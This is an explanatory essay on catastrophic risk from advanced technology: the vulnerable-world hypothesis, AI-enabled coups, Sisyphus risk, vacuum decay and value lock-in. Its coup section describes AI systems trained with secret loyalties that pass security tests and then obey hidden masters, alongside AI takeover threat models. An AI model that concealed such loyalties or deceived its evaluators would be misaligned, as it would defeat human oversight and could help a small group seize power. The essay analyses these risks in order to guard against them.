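Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. There is little evidence for or against it, partly because, as Nielsen points out, any route to extinction that people can already describe in detail does not need superhuman intelligence to discover. Nobody can therefore give a worked example of a route that only a superintelligence would find, which makes the hypothesis hard to support and almost impossible to refute.

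### How risk grows with the number of actors

Suppose N people have the means to cause a global catastrophe, and each has an independent chance p of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy, whatever the penalty. The table uses a p of one in a million per year, only as an illustration.

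| People with the means | Chance of catastrophe each year | The same, if defences stop 99% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.00001% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1.0% |
| 10 million | over 99.99% | 9.5% |

Defences that stop 99 per cent of attempts have the same effect as reducing the number of people with the means to make one a hundredfold. This helps, but wider access can cancel the benefit. If all eight billion people had the means, there would be about 8,000 attempts a year, and defences would have to stop all but one in 800,000 to keep the annual risk below 1 per cent.

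Making people less malicious helps little once many have access. With ten million people and no defences, halving p lowers the annual chance only from 99.995 to 99.3 per cent. Bostrom gives a more general reason. Nobody knows whether a future weapon would let one person kill a million people, a billion or everyone, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could lie anywhere across several powers of ten. Halving the number of willing attackers matters only if the number needed falls between the halved total and the original one. He suggests that halving it would cut the total risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent.

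The formula assumes that attacks are independent and equally likely to succeed. One attack might inspire others, which would make the risk higher than the formula suggests. But people who want to cause mass death have usually been bad at it. Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 members, some with scientific training, and ran chemical and biological weapons programmes, yet it killed only dozens of people. That record is reassuring only while the necessary skill is scarce, and a capable, obedient AI system would supply it.

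A small number of actors can also be dangerous if they have reasons to strike. Ten states that each have a 1 per cent annual chance of starting a catastrophe create a total annual risk of 9.6 per cent, about the same as 100,000 people who each have a one-in-a-million chance.

### A century of progress in a decade

All these dangers are harder to manage if they arrive quickly. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that once AI can do much of the work of human researchers, the world should expect very rapid technological progress, such as a century's worth in a decade. They claim this would happen even if AI did not improve itself, computing power soon stopped growing and algorithms became more efficient at a slower rate. The main reason is that raising and training a human scientist takes more than twenty years, whereas a developer can run as many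 copies of a working AI researcher as the available computers allow.

The figure is an estimate for technology as a whole, and fields that depend on slow experiments would advance more slowly. Nielsen, who also expects a large acceleration, thinks robots could shorten these delays but not eliminate all of them.

Institutions would not speed up automatically. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima. If technology advanced ten times as fast and diplomacy did not, the world would go through 230 years' worth of technical change in the time it took to reach a similar agreement. According to Bostrom, agreements take so long because somebody has to explain why they are necessary, answer objections, negotiate terms and build an organisation to enforce them, and by the time the last country joins, another may have changed its mind. Decades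 of fear during the Cold War produced only limited nuclear disarmament. In the worst case, countermeasures would have to be in place before the danger became visible. For instance, a blogger might explain how to misuse a scientific paper published only a week earlier.

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect a rapid series of hard-to-reverse decisions about new weapons of mass destruction, AI-supported dictatorships, races to claim resources in space, and what people owe to digital minds. Waiting for an aligned superintelligence to solve these problems would sometimes work, but some choices will come before it exists. AI could also make institutions faster and wiser. Moorhouse and MacAskill recommend getting helpful systems to decision-makers early.

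Greg Colbourn, commenting on the paper, objects that all this assumes people can align a superintelligence. He puts the chance that one would take over at about 90 per cent, and if it did, the other problems would never arise. Moorhouse replies that someone who thinks a takeover has a 60 per cent chance should consider work against it 60 times as important as someone who puts the chance at 1 per cent does. But work on the other problems matters in the remaining 40 per cent of cases, so the first person should still consider it about 0.4 times as important as the second does. At Colbourn's 90 per cent, this falls to about 0.1. The calculation assumes that both kinds of work are equally tractable. Colbourn denies this, because he thinks the only way to prevent a takeover is not to build superintelligence, which would make most of the other preparations unnecessary.

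### AI-enabled coups

Obedient systems could also create the opposite danger, in which very few people hold all the power. Soldiers can defeat a coup by refusing orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed in three days.

Forethought, the research organisation where Moorhouse and MacAskill work, argues in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection, even in established democracies. It describes three ways in which a small group, or one person, might seize a country:

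- Open loyalty: a head of government or military commander replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- Secret loyalty: people inside an AI company train systems to serve them and to hide it. The systems pass their security tests, armies and ministries adopt them, and they act when their real masters give the order.
- Exclusive access: a few officials or executives keep the most capable systems for themselves. They use these to plan, persuade, break into computers and design weapons until nobody can resist them.

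A plot is much more likely to stay secret if AI systems replace most of the people it needs. Suppose it needs the help of 1,000 people, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. The first figure exaggerates the difficulty, because real coups can survive some refusals.

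A government could lawfully introduce AI systems that are openly loyal to its leader. It might automate its tax office, then its police, then parts of its army, each time to save money or to keep up with a rival. No single step would look like a coup. But if the leader later ignored a court or refused to leave office, the systems might still obey, and there might be too few human officers left for their refusal to matter. A regime that did not need its people's cooperation might also be impossible to remove.

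Secret loyalty resembles the treacherous turn, except that the hidden purpose belongs to a person. It could pass from one generation to the next if AI systems helped train their successors. Ordinary alignment research might not prevent it, because the systems would be doing what the people who trained them intended.

Nobody has carried out a coup of this kind, and the AI systems of late 2026 could not run an army without people. A takeover by force would also need large numbers of robots or drones, which take time to build and are hard to hide. The case therefore rests on how past coups have worked and on the assumption that AI will eventually replace the people who could otherwise stop one. Assuming that a person would want to seize power is much safer than assuming that an AI would want it for itself, since many people have wanted it.

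The risks of human coups and AI takeovers overlap. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that someone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with the operation, and could not easily use people to keep it under control at the same time. If the AI turned out to be misaligned, the plotters would have made an AI takeover much easier.

### Spreading power or concentrating it

Spreading capability widely makes a coup harder, because rivals and citizens can defend themselves with systems of similar strength, but it also gives more people the ability to cause a catastrophe. Concentrating capability has the opposite effects.

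Bostrom's proposals for a vulnerable world show how closely the two are connected. He concludes that a general ability to survive black balls would require extremely effective policing, to stop individuals, and strong global governance, to stop states. He illustrates such policing with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI software monitors the recordings, and officials send a drone or a police unit if someone seems to be preparing an attack. This would cost $140 per person per year, or about 1 per cent of world output.

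Such a system might stop a mass murderer, but a dictator would want one too. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by one ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* describes him as arguing for larger state powers. He says the hypothesis is a reason in favour of them, but does not say whether that reason outweighs the dangers.

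Nielsen leans towards spreading power. He asks whether any given safety project makes AI companies more central and powerful or builds up institutions and defences elsewhere. With low confidence, he favours releasing the most capable models openly, partly because outsiders could then test them more thoroughly. This fits badly with his warning about recipes for ruin, since nobody can recall a released model and removing its safeguards takes little effort.

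The choice is less stark if access can vary by task. A government could let everyone use a superintelligence for medicine, law or running a business but restrict its use for designing viruses. That would leave most people with a good deal of economic and political strength while keeping N small for the most dangerous tasks. But enforcing the restriction requires control over the systems themselves, which gives some of the power back to whoever enforces it.

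### Proposed ways out

Defensive technology could reduce the first danger without putting anyone in charge of everything. Bostrom uses the term differential technological development for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection arrives first. Examples include detecting disease outbreaks faster and having a few closely monitored companies make synthetic DNA to order instead of selling synthesis machines to anyone. A related programme, d/acc, emphasises defences that do not depend on a central authority.

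However, nothing guarantees that defence will be cheaper than attack. Anyone can start a fire for nothing, but Nielsen cites an estimate that the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fires. A society can afford those costs for fire, but perhaps not for several weapons that are each a hundred times as destructive. Some attacks may have no practical defence at all, and if even one has none, good defences against all the others would not help. Defensive technology also does little against a coup from within, because the plotters may control it.

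Shared control is meant to reduce both dangers. Forethought recommends that AI companies give several independent parties access to their most capable systems, and that governments buy the AI for critical functions from more than one supplier. The risk of abuse depends on how control is shared. Suppose five parties share a superintelligence, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wanting to abuse it. If any one of them can use it alone, the chance that somebody will abuse it is 41 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single owner. If every major use needs the consent of three of the five, the chance that enough of them want to abuse it is below 1 per cent.

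The parties might not stay independent, though. One could bribe or threaten the others, or all five could agree to exclude the rest of the world. Requiring consent also slows the response to an emergency. Countries may have more incentive to cooperate than it seems. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that superintelligence would create so much wealth that a guaranteed 80 per cent of it is worth far more to a country than an 80 per cent chance of all of it and a 20 per cent chance of nothing. A leading country could therefore promise to share in return for a calmer race. They admit that such a promise would be very hard to make credible, and Colbourn adds that rivals who did not believe it might sabotage the leader's systems.

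AI systems that refuse unlawful orders would restore part of the protection that human soldiers and officials have provided. Forethought wants companies to set rules that bar their AI systems from helping with a coup, and to have outsiders check the systems for secret loyalties. An automated army built this way would follow its commander in a lawful war but refuse an order to arrest members of parliament. Because every copy would refuse in the same way, the protection could be more reliable than human conscience, which varies from one soldier to the next.

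Because the army's AI systems would be uniform, one mistake or hidden instruction could affect all of them. The law is also least clear during a constitutional crisis, when two people may each claim to be the lawful president, and a ruler with a compliant legislature can change the law. Many armed forces will not want weapons that can refuse orders. Refusal can also make control harder, because a system that may disobey on principle could disobey by mistake when people are trying to correct it. Developers could limit this risk by designing systems that stop when they refuse an order but still let authorised people examine them or switch them off. None of this helps if the plotters can retrain the system, so somebody other than the ruler has to guard the training process.

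Delay would give people time to develop the other protections. Nielsen supports a pause or slowdown, together with new institutions for governing technology. Stopping all technology would be unrealistic, and Bostrom points out that the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Giving up particular lines of research can work, as with mirror bacteria, but only a few scientists were working on them and almost nobody stood to gain much. Superintelligence would be harder to give up because many companies and governments are competing for an enormous prize.

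Some measures would only slow the fastest period of change. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest compulsory safety tests before release, which would probably need an international agreement, since otherwise countries that ignored the tests would gain an advantage. They also suggest speeding up some AI progress now. If developers find the easy improvements in algorithms early, fewer will remain when AI systems take over the research, and a shortage of computing power will limit the acceleration sooner. Colbourn calls speeding up progress now reckless because nobody knows exactly when AI systems will start to improve themselves rapidly.

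A pause could also preserve an existing imbalance of power. If one government or company was well ahead when the pause began, everyone else would have to trust it not to use the systems it already had. An agreement to stop building more capable systems would therefore need rules for who could use the existing ones, and some way for outsiders to check that those rules were followed.

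## Catastrophes after a safe transition

A catastrophe could still happen even if developers align the first superintelligences and nobody uses them to seize power, although the argument for safety through capability implies that the worst should then be over. A nuclear war or a pandemic might strike before the new systems had made the world safe, and destroy these systems along with much else. Later, a very advanced civilisation might face dangers that no weaker one could create.

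### Sisyphus risk

A catastrophic setback is a disaster that returns civilisation to the technological level of at least a hundred years earlier without ending it. William MacAskill thinks that even if one killed 99.9 per cent of people, leaving about eight million, the chance of eventually regaining today's technology would be well over 95 per cent. But the survivors' descendants would then have to develop superintelligence again, and that second attempt might go wrong. In December 2025 he named this extra danger "Sisyphus risk", after the figure in Greek myth who must push the same boulder uphill for ever.

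Let p be the chance of an existential catastrophe during one passage through the time of perils, and q the chance that a civilisation that gets through then suffers a catastrophic setback. If there can be only one rerun, and it is as dangerous as the first passage, the total risk is

p + (1 − p)qp.

The second term is the chance of surviving the first passage, suffering a setback and then failing the rerun. MacAskill uses Ord's estimate of one in six, or about 17 per cent, for p and supposes that q is 10 per cent. The second term is then 1.4 per cent, and the total rises to about 18.4 per cent.

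If a setback can follow every passage, a civilisation that suffers one is back where it started and faces the same eventual risk E as before. So E = p + (1 − p)qE, which gives

E = p / (1 − (1 − p)q).

The table applies both formulas to a p of 17 per cent.

| Chance of a setback, q | Total risk with one rerun | Total risk with unlimited reruns | Average number of passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.4% | 18.5% | 1.1 |
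| 50% | 24.1% | 29.1% | 1.7 |
| 90% | 29.7% | 67.2% | 4.0 |

Sisyphus risk is small unless setbacks are likely, but it greatly changes the importance of some dangers. Ord estimates the direct existential risk from nuclear war at about 0.1 per cent. Suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that a nuclear war sets civilisation back after the arrival of advanced AI, and that the rerun of the transition carries a 10 per cent risk. This adds 0.5 percentage points, making the total risk from nuclear war six times the direct risk. Even so, with p at 17 per cent and q at 10 per cent, lowering p by one percentage point reduces the total risk about six times as much as the same reduction in q, because p applies to every passage.

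The rerun could be more or less dangerous than the first transition. Survivors might be more cautious, or they might have worse governments and fewer natural resources. MacAskill expects a rerun to be worse because he suspects that present society is handling AI unusually well, though the standard is low. If the first transition carries a 5 per cent risk from AI and the rerun 20 per cent, a 10 per cent chance of a setback adds about 2 percentage points to the total risk from AI.

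A commenter on MacAskill's article objected that the model treats all risk as chance, like the flip of a fair coin. Some of the risk may instead reflect ignorance, as with a coin that has either two heads or two tails, but nobody knows which. The first flip of that coin reveals the result of every later flip. If alignment is like this, a civilisation that has solved it once will solve it again, and the rerun adds no risk. MacAskill agreed that this lowers the risk of a rerun.

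When a risk estimate reflects both chance and ignorance, surviving once lowers it, but not to zero. Suppose people think it equally likely that building superintelligence carries no risk and that it carries a 34 per cent risk, for an average of 17 per cent. Surviving once makes the no-risk case more probable, so the estimated risk of the second passage falls to about 13.5 per cent.

### How a setback might happen

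MacAskill thinks even the worst engineered pandemic would probably leave survivors, such as submarine crews, remote islanders and researchers in Antarctica. AI could let many people create such a disease well before society has defenses against it. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors too, especially in the Southern Hemisphere, although an AI-driven arms race might greatly enlarge the arsenals first. A third possible catastrophe is a failed AI takeover, in which people and loyal AI systems win but the fighting destroys power grids and other infrastructure.

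His fourth route is a gradual decline with no single disaster. After some frightening accidents, an anti-technology movement wins a complete ban on advanced AI while birth rates keep falling. Over several centuries, industries such as chipmaking lose the people and knowledge they need, and by 2400 a few hundred million people live with much simpler technology. When the population recovers, people develop AI again. A commenter doubted this route because groups with high birth rates would tend to replace those with low ones.

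Another commenter thought that a 10 per cent chance of a setback was too high, because robots don't catch diseases or need farms. If machines could already run mines and power stations, a pandemic might kill most people without ending advanced technology. This is a good objection for pandemics but a weaker one for wars, since an enemy would have good reason to target data centres and chip factories.

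### Whether the survivors would know how to align AI

A rerun of the AI transition would be much safer if the survivors still knew how to align AI. MacAskill expects them to lose most of this knowledge unless people prepare. Solid-state drives can start losing data after a few years without power. Hard drives last longer, but after decades of disuse they often need specialists to restart them. Even an intact copy of an aligned system would be useless without working chips and compatible software. Much of the knowledge is also unwritten, such as which training methods work in practice. Farming skills would probably survive a collapse because so many people have them, but few people do alignment research.

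Several commenters were more hopeful:

- People can copy files cheaply from one device to the next, so the data can outlast any single drive.
- The most important ideas might fit into a small book.
- Survivors would have strong reasons to search the ruins, because anyone who recovered an advanced technology could become rich.
- Some superintelligent systems might keep running on the remaining hardware for decades and help to preserve themselves.

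A civilisation able to build a superintelligence might also rediscover alignment methods easily, because some current ones, including those based on reinforcement learning, closely resemble the methods that make AI systems capable. But current methods might not work on a superintelligence, in which case rediscovering them would not help. The worst case may be that survivors recover instructions for building powerful AI but none for aligning it. MacAskill suggests printing the main findings of alignment research on acid-free paper or microfilm and storing them in several places, which would cost very little.

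### When the first passage ends

MacAskill originally wrote that the first passage lasts until humanity reaches robust existential security, which he described as stable, aligned superintelligence together with reasonably good global governance. A commenter objected that a later setback is much less plausible in such a world. MacAskill agreed and now ends the first passage when people have solved alignment even for superintelligence, which he expects to happen before they have good global governance. In another comment, a reader argues that a hundred years is not quite the right measure of a setback, because the важный question is whether the disaster destroys every aligned superintelligence.

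Sisyphus risk therefore exists only between solving alignment and making the world secure, and q depends on the length of that interval. If the chance of a setback is 1 per cent each year, q is about 10 per cent over ten years and 1 per cent over one year. MacAskill thinks there could be many opportunities for very large mistakes in the first few decades, when several rival powers might have superintelligence and cooperate badly.

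He sees this as a modest argument for having one broadly trusted coalition in control, since there would be fewer independent powers able to start a world war. A commenter replied that a country about to gain such control might provoke its rivals to attack first, so the attempt to shorten the dangerous interval could cause the setback.

### Dangers that need advanced technology

A civilisation that spread to many star systems could survive the loss of any one of them, but disasters that spread by themselves would still threaten it. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025), a widely discussed forum post, lists disasters that might destroy a civilisation of any size, including self-replicating machines, strange matter and vacuum decay.

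A self-replicating probe would travel to another star, use the material there to build copies of itself, and send them on. If the number of probes doubled with each round of copying, one probe would become more than 100 billion after 37 rounds, roughly one for every star in the galaxy. Somebody might program such probes to destroy any civilisation they found, or copying errors might make harmless ones dangerous. Machines of this kind are almost certainly possible, since living cells already copy themselves. However, in a comment on JordanStone's post, Lukas Finnveden argues that an advanced civilisation could defend itself by watching for the probes and destroying them before there were too many.

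Distance also favours the defender. Finnveden points out that an attacker has to concentrate a great deal of energy on a very small target, which the defender can move unpredictably. An attacker firing a laser from ten light years away sees the target as it was ten years earlier, and the beam takes another ten years to arrive. A space station that changed its speed by one metre per second at the start of those 20 years would end up about 630,000 kilometres from where the attacker expected it. JordanStone at first thought that attack would have the advantage, but favours defence in the sequel, *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026). But probes that multiplied unnoticed in uninhabited space would be harder to stop.

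Strange matter is a hypothetical substance made partly of strange quarks, which ordinary atoms do not contain. Some theories imply that it would be more stable than ordinary matter and might convert any matter it touched. Neutron star collisions or very advanced technology might produce small pieces of it, called strangelets, but nobody has observed any. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, a guide to research on the distant future of the universe, lists an official study of whether a collider at Brookhaven could make strangelets or trigger vacuum decay. JordanStone guesses a 20 per cent chance that such a disaster is possible, and suggests that a very advanced civilisation might repel strange matter with gravitational waves.

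*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* dismisses galaxy-destroying weapons as unreasonable speculation. It calculates that pulling all the Milky Way's stars apart would take about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, as much energy as converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns would release. This is a strong objection to a single enormous bomb, but not to a disaster that spreads using energy released from what it destroys, as vacuum decay would.

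### Vacuum decay

In physics, fields fill all of space, and particles are disturbances in these fields. A vacuum is the state of the fields without any particles. This state may have less energy than every similar state but not the least energy possible, just as a mountain lake can lie still with lower ground beyond the ridge. Physicists call such a state a false, or metastable, vacuum. Vacuum decay would begin if a small region crossed the energy barrier to a state of lower energy, the true vacuum.

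*Destroying the universe* compares this with a fizzy drink, where a bubble of gas has to reach a certain size before it can grow. In the simplest model, a bubble of true vacuum of radius R has the energy

E = 4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³ΔV,

where σ is the energy needed for each unit of the bubble's surface and ΔV is the energy released by each unit of its volume. If σ and ΔV are both 1, a bubble of radius 1 costs 8.4 units of energy, one of radius 2 costs 16.8, and one of radius 3 costs nothing. Bubbles smaller than 2σ/ΔV shrink and disappear, while larger ones keep growing. The wall would soon be moving at almost the speed of light, so people would have almost no warning. The laws governing particles would be different inside, and chemistry as we know it would be impossible.

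The Standard Model, physicists' best theory of particles, suggests that the present vacuum may be a false vacuum. *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* (Strumia, 2023) extends the theory to very strong values of the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass. The energy barrier appears to peak at about 10¹⁰ gigaelectronvolts (GeV), and beyond it the energy falls below that of the present vacuum. This assumes the theory holds far beyond the energies experiments have reached. It also depends on precise measurements, especially of the top quark's mass, and within present uncertainties the vacuum might be completely stable. If it is a false vacuum, it is extremely unlikely to decay without a trigger, even over billions of years.

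Deliberately triggering vacuum decay would take little energy. If the barrier is at 10¹⁰ GeV, Strumia calculates that a bubble able to grow needs about 500 joules, roughly the energy needed to lift a 50-kilogram weight by one metre. But about 1,000 Higgs bosons would have to overlap in a region far smaller than a proton, and even a very energetic collision between a few particles almost never produces such a state. The chance falls roughly as e⁻ᴺ, where N is the number of bosons, so for 1,000 bosons it is about 1 in 10⁴³⁴. Strumia concludes that even collisions between the most energetic cosmic rays are safe.

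A civilisation with far better technology might produce the right arrangement directly. Strumia speculates about colliders that would send a wave of Higgs bosons inwards from all sides, and even about controlling the resulting bubble to extract energy. *Destroying the universe* argues that creating such a wave is probably impossible. One design would need a particle accelerator about 25 times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Moon. Each boson would also have to arrive as a spherical shell closing in on a point, whereas bosons from ordinary collisions fly off from one place in one direction. Debris from failed collisions would probably ruin the arrangement.

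Physicists disagree about whether tiny black holes would also trigger vacuum decay, and making one might take an accelerator nearly the size of the galaxy. *Destroying the universe* estimates a chance of about 90 per cent that the present vacuum is false, and about 25 per cent that an advanced civilisation could trigger its decay. More than half of that 25 per cent comes from possible effects of quantum gravity, for which nobody has a tested theory.

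Physicists are divided on whether the vacuum is metastable. For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) contacted 105 researchers and received 20 answers. The respondents put the chance of metastability at 45.6 per cent on average. Seven gave 10 per cent or less, seven gave at least 70 per cent, and six gave 50 per cent, often to show that they did not know.

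They disagreed even more about whether arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger decay in a metastable vacuum. Eleven of the 20 answered 0 per cent and five answered between 90 and 100 per cent. Stone and colleagues report an average of 18.8 per cent, but the five highest answers alone would bring it to at least 22.5 per cent, so one of these published figures must be wrong.

The most common reason for answering zero was that if anything could trigger decay, nature would already have done so, either in the hot early universe or in the billions of years since. *Destroying the universe* argues that this is unconvincing for a galactic civilisation, because nature has produced many violent collisions between two particles but, as far as anyone knows, has never brought a thousand together in a precise pattern. Respondents at the other extreme believed that a sufficiently advanced civilisation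 could do anything the laws of physics allow. Finnveden replies that the laws allow a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, but nobody could build one because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms.

The survey also has a selection problem. Some physicists declined to take part because they feared journalists would present the results as a warning about current colliders. Stone and colleagues suspect the same fear led some respondents to give low answers, and stress that the results have no bearing on the safety of existing or planned machines.

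### Many settlements, many chances

If one settlement could destroy all the others, every new settlement would add to the danger. The LessWrong version of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* mentions potentially hundreds of thousands of independent actors. Suppose 100,000 star systems each have an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering such a disaster. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or about 63 per cent. With 300,000 systems it is about 95 per cent. If the same chance applied again every century, 100,000 systems would have less than a 1 per cent chance of avoiding disaster for five centuries. JordanStone concludes that such a disaster is practically inevitable without extremely effective government across the galaxy.

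These figures apply only if the disaster is physically possible. If there is a 75 per cent chance that nothing could trigger vacuum decay, the risk of someone triggering it can't exceed 25 per cent, however many settlements there are and however long they last. The calculation also assumes that no settlement learns from the others or becomes more careful over time.

In a comment on JordanStone's post, Ord considers this danger alongside the benefit of settling several planets. In his example, each planet has a 10 per cent chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone. A planet that destroys only itself can be resettled from the others.

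| Number of planets | Risk of losing everything each century |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 6 | 0.0007% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% |

The risk is lowest at six planets and rises again as more are added. Ord chose the numbers arbitrarily, so six is not an estimate of the safest number, but the example shows that both sides of the debate could be right about different stages of settlement. He thinks the risk depends on the number of independently governed systems rather than the number of people. Doubling the population of a well-governed system would not necessarily double the chance that it triggered a disaster.

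### Proposed remedies

The first post's answer is a galactic government, which would have to spread at least as fast as the settlers and be impossible to overthrow or avoid. It would also need to know every route to disaster, observe everyone who might take one, and be able to stop them. JordanStone admits that this amounts to a description of God, and recommends banning interstellar travel until people have solved the problem.

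The sequel considers less extreme remedies. It argues that disaster is almost certain only if the settlements are powerful, numerous and free to develop in different directions, so removing any one of these conditions would reduce the danger.

Limiting each settlement's energy could make it too weak to cause some disasters, but a stronger power would have to enforce the limit. Sending the same AI systems to every star would make the settlements behave more alike, but would also give them the same weaknesses. A civilisation could also send out only machines to gather resources, while people lived at home or in virtual worlds that gave them no access to dangerous equipment.

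JordanStone also gives a reason for less alarm, which is that advanced civilisations may tend to reach similar moral conclusions. Few of them would then want to risk destroying everyone, and perhaps none would need policing. This would help most against deliberate attacks, since a careful civilisation with excellent values might still make a mistake in an experiment whose danger it did not understand. In the sequel, JordanStone is less certain than the first post's title suggests, and puts the chance that dangers on this scale are real at 20 to 70 per cent, "depending on the day". JordanStone thinks the most useful work now is on AI alignment and general improvements to the world.

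### Replies to the case against settlement

One reply is that settlements would soon be too far apart to destroy one another. Jelle Donders argued, in a comment on the first post, that probes leaving in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light would separate at nearly twice that speed, so no disaster could reach them all. Dan Keys pointed out that, under special relativity, if two probes leave the same place in opposite directions at 70 per cent of the speed of light, then measured from either one, the other recedes at about 94 per cent, not 140. A signal, or a wall of vacuum decay, could still get from one to the other.

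The expansion of the universe would take about 20 billion years to separate them. Keys got this figure from an AI chatbot, though Donders thought it seemed accurate. A disaster could cross the whole Milky Way in about 100,000 years.

The fastest settlers might still escape. Suppose a fleet leaves at 99 per cent of the speed of light and vacuum decay begins behind it a million years later. If we ignore cosmic expansion, the wall gains one light year on the fleet every hundred years and catches it about 100 million years after its departure. At 99.99 per cent of the speed of light, the fleet would have about 10 billion years, long enough for cosmic expansion to matter. *Destroying the universe* models this on the scale of galaxies. Only those at the frontier survive, and if settlement is too slow to outrun the decay, almost nothing does.

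A more convincing objection is that most of these disasters require unconfirmed physics. In the comments on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, one reader argues that a civilisation able to collect most of a star's energy could defend itself against nearly everything else, and that a better title would have called the dangers "unacknowledged tail risks". JordanStone answers that each danger may be unlikely, but at least one or two on a long list are probably real. This would be persuasive if the dangers were independent, since ten independent possibilities with a 10 per cent chance each give a 65 per cent chance that at least one is real. But many of the listed dangers depend on how physics behaves at extreme energies, so they may well all turn out to be impossible.

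Finnveden also expects people to solve the problem before it becomes serious. He thinks settling other stars is so difficult that very intelligent AI will probably come first and, if it is aligned, have plenty of time to find solutions. Another commenter suggests that AI monitors could travel with the settlers and enforce the law. If these replies are right, the safety of space settlement again depends on alignment, and on governments agreeing what the monitors should forbid.

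*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* answers a 2018 argument by Phil Torres, who expects settlers to evolve into many species that have different values and fear one another. He considers any delay in colonisation desirable. The paper replies that human aggression comes from natural selection, which future beings would leave behind. This does not fully answer Torres, because a peaceful civilisation might still attack a neighbour if it feared being attacked first. The paper's better point is that messages within the solar system take minutes or hours, so governing Mars together with Earth would be much easier than governing settlements thousands of light years away.

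*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* also argues that a species confined to one planet will eventually die in a natural disaster. This is probably true, but it is not a reason to hurry. The paper cites a traditional estimate that an asteroid impact has a one in 100 million chance per year of causing human extinction. At that rate, humanity would have an even chance of going about 69 million years without such an impact.

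Space settlement could not protect people quickly. *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* cites an estimate that building a Martian colony able to feed a million people would take at least a century. Nautilus' *Why Colonizing the Galaxy Is the Highest Good* strongly favours expansion but accepts that later generations can make the final decision and that keeping civilisation intact matters more today.

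An early launch would not necessarily settle the matter either. JordanStone notes that the first interstellar ships would probably be slow, so faster ones could overtake them and bring the settlers under a later agreement. That agreement might be much harder to change, because a government able to stop every dangerous experiment in the galaxy could also stop anyone who wanted to replace it.

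## Lasting mistakes in a technologically mature world

Lock-in is a state in which particular values, rulers or institutions become practically impossible to change. For example, a government that nobody could replace would keep its mistakes along with its achievements. Lock-in could happen without deaths or destruction, and the people living under it might never notice what they had lost.

### How values could last for millions of years

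*AGI and Lock-In* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman; Forethought, October 2022) defines lock-in as a large drop in uncertainty about the long-run future. Many outcomes are possible before lock-in, but only a few are realistic afterwards. A locked-in society may still change. For example, it might be stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust.

Rulers have never controlled the distant future, because they die, cannot choose the values of the next generation, and leave instructions that later officials reinterpret. AI could remove all three obstacles. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, summarises how a dominant power could preserve a constitution indefinitely:

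1. It trains an AI system to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives this system control of the police and the armed forces, or builds every military robot to obey the constitution.
3. It stores exact copies of the system in several places.
4. It regularly reloads the original to check that the working systems, which learn and change, still have the same goal.

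MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the United States Constitution means.

Digital copies can last much longer than any one machine because engineers can compare and repair them. Suppose there are eleven copies, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted in a given year, and engineers restore them all every year to the version that most of them share. The original can be lost only if at least six copies are corrupted in the same year. The chance of that is about 1 in 2.3 billion each year, so the original would have a better than 99.9 per cent chance of surviving a million years. These repairs protect against random damage but not against a flaw in the original, which every copy would repeat.

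In a technologically mature world, rulers might not die. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who could upload his mind and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A regime could also design its citizens to approve of it, so it would not need to watch them. Even without a dictator, parents who could choose their children's values might pass on the moral errors of their own time.

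Lock-in of this kind is hard to achieve. The AI system must be aligned well enough to keep its intended goal. Rivals must be unable to overthrow the arrangement, either because one power dominates the world or because defence is much easier than attack. Surprises must also become rare, which is more likely at technological maturity because few inventions remain to upset the existing order. Two countries could make a similarly lasting commitment by treaty if each could verify that the other's military AI would enforce it. Lock-in is not always bad, since such a treaty might prevent a war.

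The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, doubts that immortality alone would produce stable values or a takeover. He adds that even a power that dominated Earth would face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. That would rule out permanent lock-in, but would still allow it to last longer than animals have existed. A more practical doubt is that a constitution has to cover situations its writers never imagined. Consulting the original system would show how it would decide, but not whether its makers would have approved. *Weak point in "most important century"*, from the blog Cold Takes, lists lock-in among the weakest parts of its author's own case that this century could shape the far future, and calls his earlier treatment "pretty hand-wavy".

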